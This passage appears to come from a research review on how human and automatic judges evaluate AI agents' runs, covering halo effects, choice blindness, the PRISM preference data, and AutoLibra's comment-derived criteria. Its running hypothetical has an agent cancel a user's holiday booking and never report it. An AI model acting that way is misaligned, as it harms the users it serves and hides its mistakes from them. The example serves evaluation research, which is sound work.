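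*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reduced nine ratings of AI managers to two factors, also named warmth and competence, which accounted for 43% and 22% of the variance. Its method forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so the result can't show that people judge the two qualities independently.

### Remedies for halo

Ali and colleagues recommend that panels score dimensions in separate sessions or assign each dimension to a group of specialists, and that vendors supply evidence for each dimension. Ali and colleagues have not tried these changes, but other sources provide some evidence on each.

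The advice to score one quality at a time is nearly as old as the term "halo effect". *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s, tells supervisors to rate everyone on one ability before moving on to the next. In the main tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automatic judges also assess one criterion per request. This is easy for a language model, which can start each request afresh, but a person who has just scored a run for safety will remember that score when scoring efficiency. Using a different person for each criterion avoids this, but each of them has to read every run, and the annotators of LongRCA Bench typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run. Putting the criteria in a random order takes less work. Order affects halo, according to research cited in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, but randomizing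 it only spreads the effect across the criteria.

Evaluators can also hide whatever might cause the halo. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest for programs that turn data into sentences, which collected ratings of naturalness and quality separately. Crowd workers who rated naturalness did not see the data, so they could not mark a fluent sentence down for getting a fact wrong. For an agent, one judge could rate the closing message without seeing the actions, and another could rate the actions without seeing the message. This only works for criteria that a judge can assess from part of a run, unlike honesty, which requires comparing the message with the actions.

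The evidence on whether specialists score criteria separately is mixed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of 1,600 summaries on four criteria. The crowd workers' four scores came close to measuring a single quality, while experts distinguished the criteria better. But in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated AI responses about mental health barely separated the severity of a possible harm from its likelihood, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. These experts also applied very different standards from one another. One of them gave 92% of responses a 2 for whether the AI kept appropriate boundaries. Having a different specialist score each dimension prevents one person's general impression from linking the scores, but each score may then reflect that specialist's standards. The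 scores may also still be linked if all the specialists watch the same polished demonstration and are impressed by it.

Asking judges to look for evidence isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the workers still reported far fewer errors than the researchers found. Having judges record the source they checked or the step they relied on would at least show who had looked, but it would take longer, and these workers earned only 60 pence for each pair of answers.

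Any of these remedies could lower the correlations between sub-scores without making the scores more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to four groups before they rated videotaped performances. Training people to avoid rating errors such as halo reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Training them to rate accurately did improve it, but people given both kinds of training rated less accurately than those given accuracy training alone. Someone who knows that similar scores look suspicious can spread them out. A fair test of separate sessions or specialist panels would therefore plant known faults in the runs and check whether judges marked down only the criterion each fault affected.

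## Experiments and surveys on whether stated reasons explain the verdict

In the flight example, the judge voted for run B and wrote, "The first one cancelled our holiday and never told us." The judge could simply be reporting something they noticed in run A. They could also be giving the actual cause of their vote, in which case they would have voted differently if the agent had not cancelled the holiday. Or they might be defending a vote they had already cast for another reason, such as the friendlier tone of B's last message.

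Developers looking for faults can check a judge's written reason against the agent's run, even if that reason didn't cause the vote. But to learn which change would win more votes, they need to know what caused the vote, and judges may not know that themselves. Most of the evidence on this comes from judgments of faces, jam, web pages and short chatbot replies, and very little from judgments of agents' runs.

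### Where the doubt comes from

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their judgments from general beliefs about what makes someone like a thing, rather than observing those causes directly. In another of their experiments, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted nearly the same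 pattern. If people can give the same reasons without having had the experience, the reasons probably don't come from introspection.

This theory allows for accurate reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the judgment. A cancelled holiday meets both conditions, while a run's position on the screen meets neither. They acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says "these felt softer" may be describing the feeling correctly, even if the stockings' position caused it.

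The closest parallel with agents is a navigation test by Milani, Juliani and colleagues, in which judges gave much the same reasons whether or not they could identify the agent.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, tested whether people would give reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as specific, emotional and confident as the others.

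### Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with the kind of task used to produce training data for chatbots. Fifty crowd workers each read 20 short conversations and chose the better of two AI responses to each. For half of the conversations, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the worker had to explain the choice. Four times per worker, this was the response the worker had rejected. The page didn't include the other response or label the one shown as A or B.

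In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the worker raised no objection. Wu had language models compare every justification with both responses, followed by a manual check:

| Justification after a swap | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original choice | 69 | Praises details about Columbus that only the original response gave |
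| Fits the swapped response | 42 | Praises "a clear list of steps" that only the swapped response had |
| Fits either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications that fit the swapped response are the clearest cases of defending a verdict afterwards. One worker had chosen a response that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the response the worker had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". The qualities of the rejected response can't have caused the original choice.

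The 69 justifications that fit the original choice are harder to interpret. Wu sees them as a sign that workers registered the swap without being aware of it. A simpler possibility is that many workers didn't read the new page. They had made their choice less than a second before it appeared, so they could write from memory. If they didn't look at the swapped response, they couldn't have noticed the swap. In either case, these justifications describe the response the worker chose, but not necessarily why the worker chose it.

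The 91% probably overstates how often workers were fooled. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine workers who had never objected described the manipulation. They may have noticed it during the task and kept quiet, or realised only when the questions made them think about it. The published 95% interval of 86% to 94% was calculated as if the 200 trials were independent, but they came from only 50 workers, and all 18 objections came from 11 of them.

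The result also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice twice. But many of the choices must have been close, because the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

### Using justifications to catch recording errors

A program can store a vote under the wrong response. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated AI responses, in which a scoring bug went unnoticed for months. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples.

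A justification can reveal this kind of error if it describes something that only the supposedly rejected response contains. In Wu's experiment, 18 objections and 69 justifications that fit the original choice would have signaled the error in 87 of the 200 swapped trials. Another 71 justifications were too vague to help, and 42 fit the swapped response, which would have made the incorrect record seem correct.

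Justifications may work better than this when the error happens in storage. The judge then sees the response they chose while writing, so a specific justification should nearly always fit it. False alarms could still be a problem. Wu sorted only the justifications from swapped trials, so we don't know how often one from an unswapped trial would seem to fit the rejected response.

Wu also told fifteen language models, acting as automatic judges, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this false statement 1.5% of the time when it had given reasons with its first answer, compared with 51.7% when it had given only the letter of its choice. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often without their earlier reasons to refer to, but six almost never accepted it in either condition. So for some automatic judges, storing a reason with the verdict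 makes a later mix-up easier to catch. Wu did not test whether this works for people.

The 91% may not apply to agents' runs. Wu's workers saw only one response, whereas judges using the Minecraft form had both videos on the same page as the justification box and could look back at either. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation sites often keep both responses in view. Runs also contain memorable events, so a judge who has just rejected an agent for cancelling a holiday would probably object if told they had preferred it.

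Other differences could make swaps harder to notice. A run of 150 steps is much harder to remember than a paragraph, and two competent runs may differ only in details that a judge soon forgets. Judges might also miss swaps between very different runs, since Johansson and colleagues found that participants missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as between similar ones. To find out whether judges would notice, someone would have to repeat Wu's experiment with agents' runs, keeping both runs in view for half of the judges.

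### Revealed weights in the PRISM data

Surveys can compare people's reasons with their verdicts without deceiving anyone. The largest dataset of this kind is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It covers 1,500 people who talked to chatbots, not agents, in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to say how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in general. Each then held about six conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening message and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated the best answer on the same qualities, said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it, and commented in their own words.

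Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 of these people. They estimated revealed weights, which measure how strongly each feature of a response predicts its rating, with a regression of this form:

rating = conversation level + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation level absorbs everything that the answers to one message have in common. If a generous rater gives four answers 70, 80, 85 and 95, and a strict one gives 20, 30, 35 and 45, both contribute the same information, because only the differences within a conversation affect the weights. The model and position effects allow for people liking a particular model, or the first answer on the screen, for reasons unrelated to the measured features.

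| Feature of the response | Change in rating | Did the survey ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Similarity in meaning to the participant's message | +3.69 | Yes, as helpfulness and relevance |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Few defects, such as cut-off or repeated text | +1.58 | Yes, as coherence |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 | Yes, as safety |

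Each figure is the change in rating points when a feature increases by one standard deviation and the other features are held constant. Length had the largest weight, although none of the sliders covered it.

Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so a longer answer often had room for one more useful fact. The weight on length therefore doesn't mean that people reward padding. It was much smaller, at 1.84 points, when participants later compared two answers from the same model. Those answers were more alike, which may explain some of the drop. A weight estimated on answers this short is weak evidence of how judges would react to an agent that turns a two-page report into a ten-page one.

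### Stated reasons and perceived qualities

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people's reasons matched the measured features. When someone said that factuality had mattered a lot in a particular choice, the chosen answer contained barely more names and numbers than the others. On a standardised scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the average link between a reason and the corresponding feature was about 0.03, while the link between a reason and the participant's own rating of the answer on that quality was 0.55.

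On this evidence, a reason is mainly a report of what the judge perceived, but both numbers should be read with caution. Participants gave the rating and the reason together, after the conversation, in almost the same words: "This response was well-written" and "I chose this response because it was well-written". Some of the 0.55 may come from answering two similar questions in the same way.

The 0.03 may be low because the features measured the qualities poorly. The number of names and numbers in an answer, a crude measure of factuality, had almost no relation to how factual people thought the answer was. People did find longer answers more factual. Someone who writes "I chose it because it was factual" could therefore be honestly reporting an impression that came partly from the answer's length, and a developer who responded by adding more names and numbers might not win any more votes.

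The general priorities people stated at the start gave a similar result. People who said a quality was important to them did not, on average, give more weight to the corresponding text feature. They did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Much of the mismatch between stated priorities and ratings may have come from the text features, but a researcher who had only those features would have concluded that people don't know what they want. Perceived qualities also beat a measured one in McKee and colleagues' coin game, which did involve agents.

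### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Written comments were more informative about length. Chen and colleagues searched them for requests for shorter or longer answers, using rules that missed many indirect requests. For each person, they took the share of that person's other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation shift towards requests for shorter answers was associated with a length weight 0.78 points lower. The link remained when they used only comments from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on comments that people wrote after giving the ratings.

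People's relative priorities among the seven general qualities added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length. This is not very surprising, since none of the sliders mentioned length, and a fairer comparison would have included one that did. Still, the result is a good reason to ask judges about concrete features. A comment that an agent "asked me to confirm every click" may predict a judge's future votes better than a high importance rating for efficiency.

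Requests about length, however, showed no detectable link with how the same person had weighted length in that conversation. A single conversation has at most four first answers to compare, so the estimate is noisy. A request may also be a reaction to the answers shown. Someone who found all four answers too long will ask for shorter ones, even if the longest was the best of the four.

Knowing these things about a person barely helped to predict their choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual's preferences, put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's requests from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Of the twelve additions, only this one had a 95% interval above zero (0.02 to 0.24), which could be luck given twelve attempts. A more flexible model without any personal information gained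 1.11 points.

People seemed to differ in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to measure any one person's weight. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The same problem will arise with agents, because a judge who needs half an hour to read a run won't produce hundreds of verdicts. Revealed weights are therefore more realistic to estimate for a group of judges than for an individual.

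### When giving reasons changes the verdict

So far the verdict came first. But asking for reasons could also change it, for better or worse.

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the job, workers were asked only for a judgment, and in another they were also asked to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. For each version, the researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages and compared them with official labels.

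| Measure | Judgment only | Judgment and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 65% | 80% |
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of five judges combined | 86% | 92% |

These gains came without anyone reading the excerpts. Finding a supporting passage may have made workers read more carefully, and it certainly makes random clicking harder. It may also have put off careless workers, who could choose an easier job on the same website. Any of these effects helps an employer of crowd workers, but a team of experts who already take the work seriously would benefit only from more careful reading.

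McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter judgments. Keeping only the judgments whose excerpts overlapped most with other workers' excerpts raised combined accuracy from 92% to 96%. Providing excerpts added little time for workers who had done at least 20 of these tasks: they took 29 seconds per page instead of 27. Earlier research had found that trusted annotators took about twice as long when they had to provide such evidence.

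In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. The students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Analysing their reasons made their choices less like the experts' recommendations, and so did rating every course on every attribute.

Wilson and Schooler suggest a different explanation for each task. Someone who has to give reasons may settle on whatever is easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy the jam is, and choose on that basis. Someone who rates many attributes finds something good and bad about every option, so the options start to look alike. The second explanation is a concern for long forms that put the overall verdict after the sub-scores, as the Minecraft form does.

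The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks were so different. A worker who looks for a quotation will find out whether a web page has information about adopting a dog, but no quotation can show that one jam tastes better than another. The workers in the basic version of McDonnell and colleagues' job were also wrong about a third of the time, so there was plenty of carelessness to correct. Experts are also a questionable standard for taste, because a student who disagrees with them about jam may still have picked the jam they will enjoy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that a preference formed by thinking about reasons could be better informed, though they argue that it can also have negative consequences.

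Judging an agent involves questions of both fact and preference. Whether the agent cancelled the holiday is a question of fact, and asking for the step number should make the answer more accurate. Whether a cancellation that the agent later repaired is worse than twenty wasted steps is closer to a preference. For that, it seems safer to record the overall verdict before asking for reasons, so that giving reasons can't change it, though judges may then write reasons to defend the verdict they gave. Randomly assigning judges to give their reasons before or after the verdict would show how much the order matters when judging agents.

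### When reading reasons changes the verdict

Reviewers often read other people's reasons before deciding. In another version of the job, McDonnell and colleagues showed each new worker the first worker's judgment and excerpt and asked whether they agreed. They report that this review corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. That would make the final accuracy 96%, which they reached by combining the first judgment with four reviews. With one review, accuracy was 85%.

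In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found that reading an argument can change people's ratings even when it contains no new evidence. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, such as "the bedroom" for where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private. Before rating the answer, people read an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. The argument against the bedroom, for example, was that people may share one. Ratings were between 0.6 and 1.1 points lower after an argument against an answer than after an argument for it, for both correct and incorrect answers.

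People who saw arguments both for and against a correct answer still rated it about 0.7 points lower than people who saw no arguments. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters could explain part of this drop. It can't explain the gap between ratings given after an argument for the answer and those given after an argument against it, because Palta and colleagues collected those ratings together.

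Reading a reason helped in McDonnell and colleagues' study but swayed people in both directions in Palta and colleagues' study. This may be because McDonnell's reviewers read an excerpt that they could check against the page, while Palta's participants read an argument with no source to check. The reviewers agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.85), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they had all seen the first worker's answer.

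The experts who settled disagreements for LongRCA Bench read opposing arguments, like some of Palta and colleagues' participants, but they could check these against the run. In a long run, they may have checked only the steps that the rationales mentioned, and so missed a cause that neither annotator had found. Having one expert mark the cause before reading either rationale would show how often that happens.

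## Methods for turning written comments into measures

A developer with 2,000 justifications has to turn them into counts or scores. One judge in the flight example wrote, "The first one cancelled our holiday and never told us. It got the seats back, but that was luck." A program that labels tone, like the one Milani and colleagues used on the Minecraft comments, would reduce this to "negative". Other methods keep more of the content, but they require more reading or depend more on a language model.

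### Word rules

A word rule counts a comment if it contains a certain phrase. Chen and colleagues used such rules in their reanalysis of the PRISM chatbot data to find requests for shorter or longer answers. Phrases such as "too long" and "should be more concise" count as requests for a shorter answer. Their program splits each comment into clauses and ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" comes just before it, so "not too long" doesn't count. It also ignores clauses about slow replies, such as "it took too long".

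Rules take little work to apply and give the same result every time. To test their accuracy, an independent coder who had not seen the rules read 222 comments, drawn from a pool of 7,518 conversations. Precision is the share of flagged comments that contain the request, and recall is the share of comments containing the request that were flagged.

| What the rules look for | Flagged in the pool | Precision | Recall | Implied real requests |
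|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a shorter answer | 22 | 0.77 | 0.22 | about 77 |
| Request for a longer answer | 295 | 0.75 | 0.18 | about 1,230 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the real number, calculated by multiplying the number flagged by precision and dividing by recall. For shorter answers, the 95% interval for recall runs from 0.12 to 0.56, which would put the real number anywhere from about 30 to 140. Precision for mentions of formatting was 0.80. The rules mostly missed indirect requests, such as asking for more examples, which calls for a longer answer without mentioning length.

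Recall for shorter answers may be low partly because of which conversations were in the pool. Across the whole dataset, the rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of 1,396 participants, or at least 90 conversations, but only 22 were in the pool. Most of the others must have been among the 460 conversations outside the pool, which included those Chen and colleagues had used to develop the rules. The pool therefore lacked many of the requests that were easiest to find.

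With a recall of 0.2, a count of complaints is about five times too low, ignoring false alarms. A developer could correct for this if recall were the same for every agent, but it depends on how people phrase their complaints. Suppose two agents each receive 100 complaints about length. Users of the first write "too long", and the rules find 40 of them. Users of the second write "I had to scroll for ages to find the answer", and the rules find 10. The first agent then appears to have four times as many complaints as the second. A count of zero is also weak evidence that an agent has no complaints when a fault is rare. At a recall of 0.2, an agent with five real complaints has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of showing none.

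### Coding by hand

People can also sort comments using a codebook, a list of themes with a definition for each. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to develop the themes. The coder skims all the answers, labels each with one or more short codes, reusing earlier codes where possible, and then groups the codes into broader themes. The flight justification might get the codes "cancelled the wrong booking", "didn't report the mistake" and "recovered by luck".

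A human coder will recognise "I had to scroll for ages" as a complaint about length. Codes can also record direction. Milani and colleagues, for example, noted whether judges found a character's movement more or less smooth. But a count of themes doesn't record how strongly a judge felt or under what conditions the comment applied. A judge who feared losing a holiday and one who was mildly annoyed may each add one to the count for "cancelled the wrong booking".

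For a survey reported in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two of the researchers each drafted codebooks from the same 20 answers, merged them, and separately coded 30 new answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87 on one question and 0.89 on another. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha.

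This shows that two people could apply the codebook consistently, but the codebook may still lack a theme. If 5% of people raise a certain complaint, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the first 20 answers contains it. To catch missing themes, coders can keep an "other" category and add a theme when similar comments collect there.

### Coding by language model

The same researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 apply the finished codebook to the remaining answers. On the 30 test answers, agreement among the two people and the model was 0.82 and 0.84, only slightly lower than between the two people alone. Researchers usually validate language-model coding by its agreement with human coders.

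In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between coders is the right standard. Three trained people and five language models applied a codebook of 72 items to 2,560 messages from conversations between teachers and an AI assistant. Since a message could have several codes, Liu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of codes both coders chose divided by the number either chose. If one coder picks A and B and another picks B and C, the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

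By that standard the models did worse. But when an education expert compared sets of codes without knowing who had produced them, the expert preferred the human's set in 51.5% of the 515 human–model comparisons with a winner. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes to the human coders' 59% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's 37% of the time. The expert thought that people had applied some codes too narrowly, and that models had overused codes that require guessing a teacher's intention. Another expert might have sided with the human coders more often.

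Agreement seems harder to reach when developing themes than when applying codes. Bergmann and colleagues had both people and GPT-5.4 develop codes and themes for 903 survey answers. They measured how far the two sources grouped the same answers together, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, and scores for codes ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 depending on the question. Only one person coded each question, so we don't know whether two people would have agreed better.

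The choice of model and prompt can also change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used 18 models on 37 labelling tasks. In 94.4% of cases where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one, and in 98.1% of cases with a real effect, at least one hid it. Accurate labelling did not prevent this. These rates are possible for someone who tries every combination, and a careful researcher would typically do much better. Still, a developer comparing complaints about two agents should choose the model and prompt before seeing which agent does better.

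### AutoLibra step by step

Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, use language models to develop criteria from comments and then score runs on them, including runs that nobody has commented on. They start with one comment on each complete run. The method then has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits each comment into aspects. An aspect consists of a behaviour in the run, what the person said about it, and a sign (positive or negative). One user praised an agent's consistent itinerary but complained that it froze near the end, which gives one positive and one negative aspect.
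2. Another model, o3-mini, clusters similar aspects into criteria. Praise for a fast agent and a complaint about a slow one belong to the same criterion. Each criterion has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
3. An automatic judge rates each run +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each criterion. An agent's score on a criterion is the share of +1s among its +1s and −1s.
4. GPT-4o matches these ratings to the aspects of the human comment on the same run. A positive aspect can only match a +1, and a negative aspect only a −1.

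Most comments contain only one or two aspects. Zhu and colleagues first tried to cluster the aspects with a standard statistical method, but it grouped them by task instead of by behaviour.

The fourth step measures the coverage and redundancy of the criteria. Coverage is the share of human aspects that match a rating, and redundancy is the share of ratings that match no human aspect. The program generates 20 sets of criteria of different sizes, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It then repeats the search around that size until the results settle. Coverage stopped improving at about 6 to 10 criteria.

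### Coverage and redundancy on two runs

Suppose two people comment on the flight runs. The first writes of run A, "It cancelled our holiday and never told us, though it did move the Lisbon flight." The second writes of run B, "It left our holiday alone, but it kept looking up the same fare rules." The comments contain five aspects, three about run A and two about run B. Suppose also that AutoLibra has produced three criteria, and that the automatic judge gives these ratings:

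| Criterion | Run A | Does the comment mention it? | Run B | Does the comment mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves other bookings alone | −1 | Yes | +1 | Yes |
| Makes the requested change | +1 | Yes | +1 | No |
| Avoids wasted steps | −1 | No | −1 | Yes |

Four of the five aspects match a rating, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%. "Never told us" has no match because no criterion deals with reporting mistakes. Two of the six ratings match nothing in the comments, so redundancy is 2/6, or 33%.

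Adding a fourth criterion, "reports its own mistakes", raises coverage to 5/5 and lowers redundancy to 2/7, or 29%. The judge rates run A −1 on it, which matches "never told us", and marks it "not applicable" for run B, which had no mistake to report.

Both unmatched ratings in the example are correct. Run A wasted steps by cancelling a booking and buying it back, and run B moved the Lisbon flight, but the people's comments mentioned neither. Redundancy would have been the same if the judge had made up both faults. Two near-identical criteria would also raise redundancy, since a comment about the behaviour might match only one of them. High redundancy can therefore mean duplicate criteria, a bad judge or short comments.

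Short comments alone can greatly increase redundancy. If eight criteria apply to a run and the comment mentions two aspects, at most two ratings will normally match. Redundancy is then at least 75%, even if the judge is right about everything.

In the experiments with Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game, redundancy was between 47% and 59%. But when people checked 40 of the automatic judge's outputs for the game, they marked 90% as fully correct. If that rate applies to all the ratings, at least three-quarters of those counted as redundant were correct. The measure mostly penalised the judge for being more thorough than the person who wrote the comment.

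This could matter for rare but serious faults. A hundred comments with an average of 1.5 aspects each contain 150 aspects, so a fault that only one person mentions accounts for less than one percentage point of coverage. The search could therefore select a set of criteria that omits that fault. For example, the judge might rate 99 runs +1 for leaving other bookings alone, but people rarely mention this when it goes right, so all 99 ratings would count as redundant.

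### How well AutoLibra's criteria hold up

The best coverage ranged from 60% on *Sotopia*, a test of social skills, to 88% on *WebArena* and *WebVoyager*, two tests of web browsing. Coverage was less than 5% worse on comments that the program had not used to create the criteria, so the criteria also applied beyond the comments they came from. Coverage doesn't show whether an unmatched aspect lacked a criterion or had one on which the judge disagreed with the person. Vague criteria can also raise coverage. A criterion such as "handles the booking well" could match almost any complaint about run A, but it would give a developer very little information. Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid vague criteria by telling the model to group only very similar behaviours.

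People checked three of the four steps, using 40 examples per step in each of five environments:

| Step | Average share fully correct | Range across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting comments into aspects | 95% | 93–98% |
| Rating runs | 92% | 85–100% |
| Matching ratings to aspects | 90% | 83–98% |

Like TRAIL's reviewers, the checkers only had to approve or reject an existing answer, so these shares are probably too high. Nobody checked the clustering directly, because a person would have had to sort more than 400 aspects. Zhu and colleagues treat good coverage as indirect evidence that the clustering works. This is reasonable, but different groupings could have similar coverage and point a developer to different problems. Having two people cluster 50 of the aspects would be a manageable test.

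The annotators may also have made the method's task easier than it would normally be. Real users wrote the comments for *CoGym*, in which people work with an agent on tasks such as travel planning, but five of the researchers wrote them for all the other environments. The researchers knew that the method needed concrete remarks about behaviour, and the instructions told annotators to avoid general comments such as "The agent is good at solving the task", which a customer is more likely to write. Comments written by researchers don't guarantee high coverage, however, since coverage was lowest for *Sotopia*, one of the environments where they wrote them.

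Zhu and colleagues compared their criteria with categories that experts had written for the same environments. On *CoGym*, nine criteria drawn from users' comments covered all five of the experts' failure categories. On *WebVoyager*, the experts had put 44% of failures under "navigation stuck", which AutoLibra divided into error recovery, wasted steps, navigation accuracy and handling of blocked pages. A developer would probably find these narrower criteria easier to act on. AutoLibra also added two criteria that the experts lacked, search strategy and the quality of the final answer.

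AutoLibra's criteria also left out things that the experts had included. On *Sotopia*, five of the experts' seven dimensions had no counterpart, including keeping secrets and following social rules. Zhu and colleagues think some of these overlap with achieving the agent's goal, but accept that the criteria miss rarer behaviour involving relationships and social rules. On *WebVoyager*, the criteria missed problems with interpreting images, to which the experts attributed 25% of failures. The annotators had seen the runs only as text, so they could hardly have commented on images.

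### Using the criteria to improve agents

Zhu and colleagues then used AutoLibra to improve agents over three rounds, with 18 newly annotated runs in each. These are the success rates from their main table:

| Round | Baba-Is-AI | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 34.8% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 38.1% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 39.7% |

For Baba-Is-AI, the text of the paper reports that success rose from 25% to 55%, but the 25% doesn't appear in either the main table or the appendix table. The appendix table shows a rise from 30% to 55% on all 40 tasks, and from 33% to 53% on the 34 tasks that weren't used to develop the criteria. The main table's figures match those for the 34 tasks, which are the fairer test.

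In the Baba-Is-AI experiment, two of the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores on the criteria, without looking at its success rate. They added worked examples of how to recognise what wins the game, among other changes. The agent also improved on tasks they had not used while rewriting, which suggests that the new instructions were generally useful. But the experiment had no control group of engineers who spent the same time with only the raw comments, or with no comments. Two capable people who watch an agent fail and rewrite its instructions three times would probably improve it even without the criteria.

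In the WebVoyager experiment, the researchers scored runs on AutoLibra's criteria and trained the agent on the top 10%. As a control, they trained it on runs selected by an automatic judge that considered only whether the agent had reached its goal, and found no significant improvement. This comparison is better evidence that the criteria helped, but the agent's earlier training had already used runs selected by a goal-only judge, so further training on such runs may have had little effect regardless. The control also doesn't show that the human comments were necessary, because a language model might have written equally useful criteria without them.

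### Related methods since AutoLibra

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests criteria against people's ratings instead of their comments. A language model proposes the criteria, and a regression on fewer than 100 human ratings weights them by how well they predict those ratings. The method can therefore keep a predictive criterion that nobody mentions, and it could drop a fault that people complain about if that fault rarely affects their ratings.

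The method outperformed the other methods on several text tasks, but its results were mixed on the one set of agent data, 72 travel-planning runs from *CoGym*. Its rank correlation with users' ratings was 0.37 with one language model as the judge and −0.03 with another. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few runs.

The closest related work from 2026 is *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues), which uses comments attached to passages of text. A language model infers a reviewer's criteria, uses them to predict the reviewer's comments on new documents, and revises the criteria where the predictions are wrong. The same model that wrote the predictions also scored them from 0 to 10 for similarity to the real comments. The average score was 2.90 without criteria, 4.66 with the first draft of the criteria, and 4.93 after revision.

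Most of that gain came from tasks where a language model had written the "reviewer's" comments from a known list of criteria. On the two tasks with human comments, the scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. Human reviewers may apply their criteria less consistently than a program does, or their criteria may be harder to put into words.

*AdaPRA* (2026), which develops criteria for data-science agents, measures how much of the agents' observed behaviour its criteria cover. Its automatic judge assigned 378 of the 387 behaviours that the method had discarded (97.7%) to one of its 17 criteria. This figure can't be compared with AutoLibra's 60% to 88%, because the behaviours came from the runs rather than from human comments. It suggests that the criteria miss few of the behaviours the program detected, but doesn't show whether people care about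 those behaviours.

He and colleagues' *SWE-Gate* turns review comments into tests that a program can run. These tests need no automatic judge, but probably only a minority of comments about agents are precise enough to convert this way.

### Faults that nobody mentions

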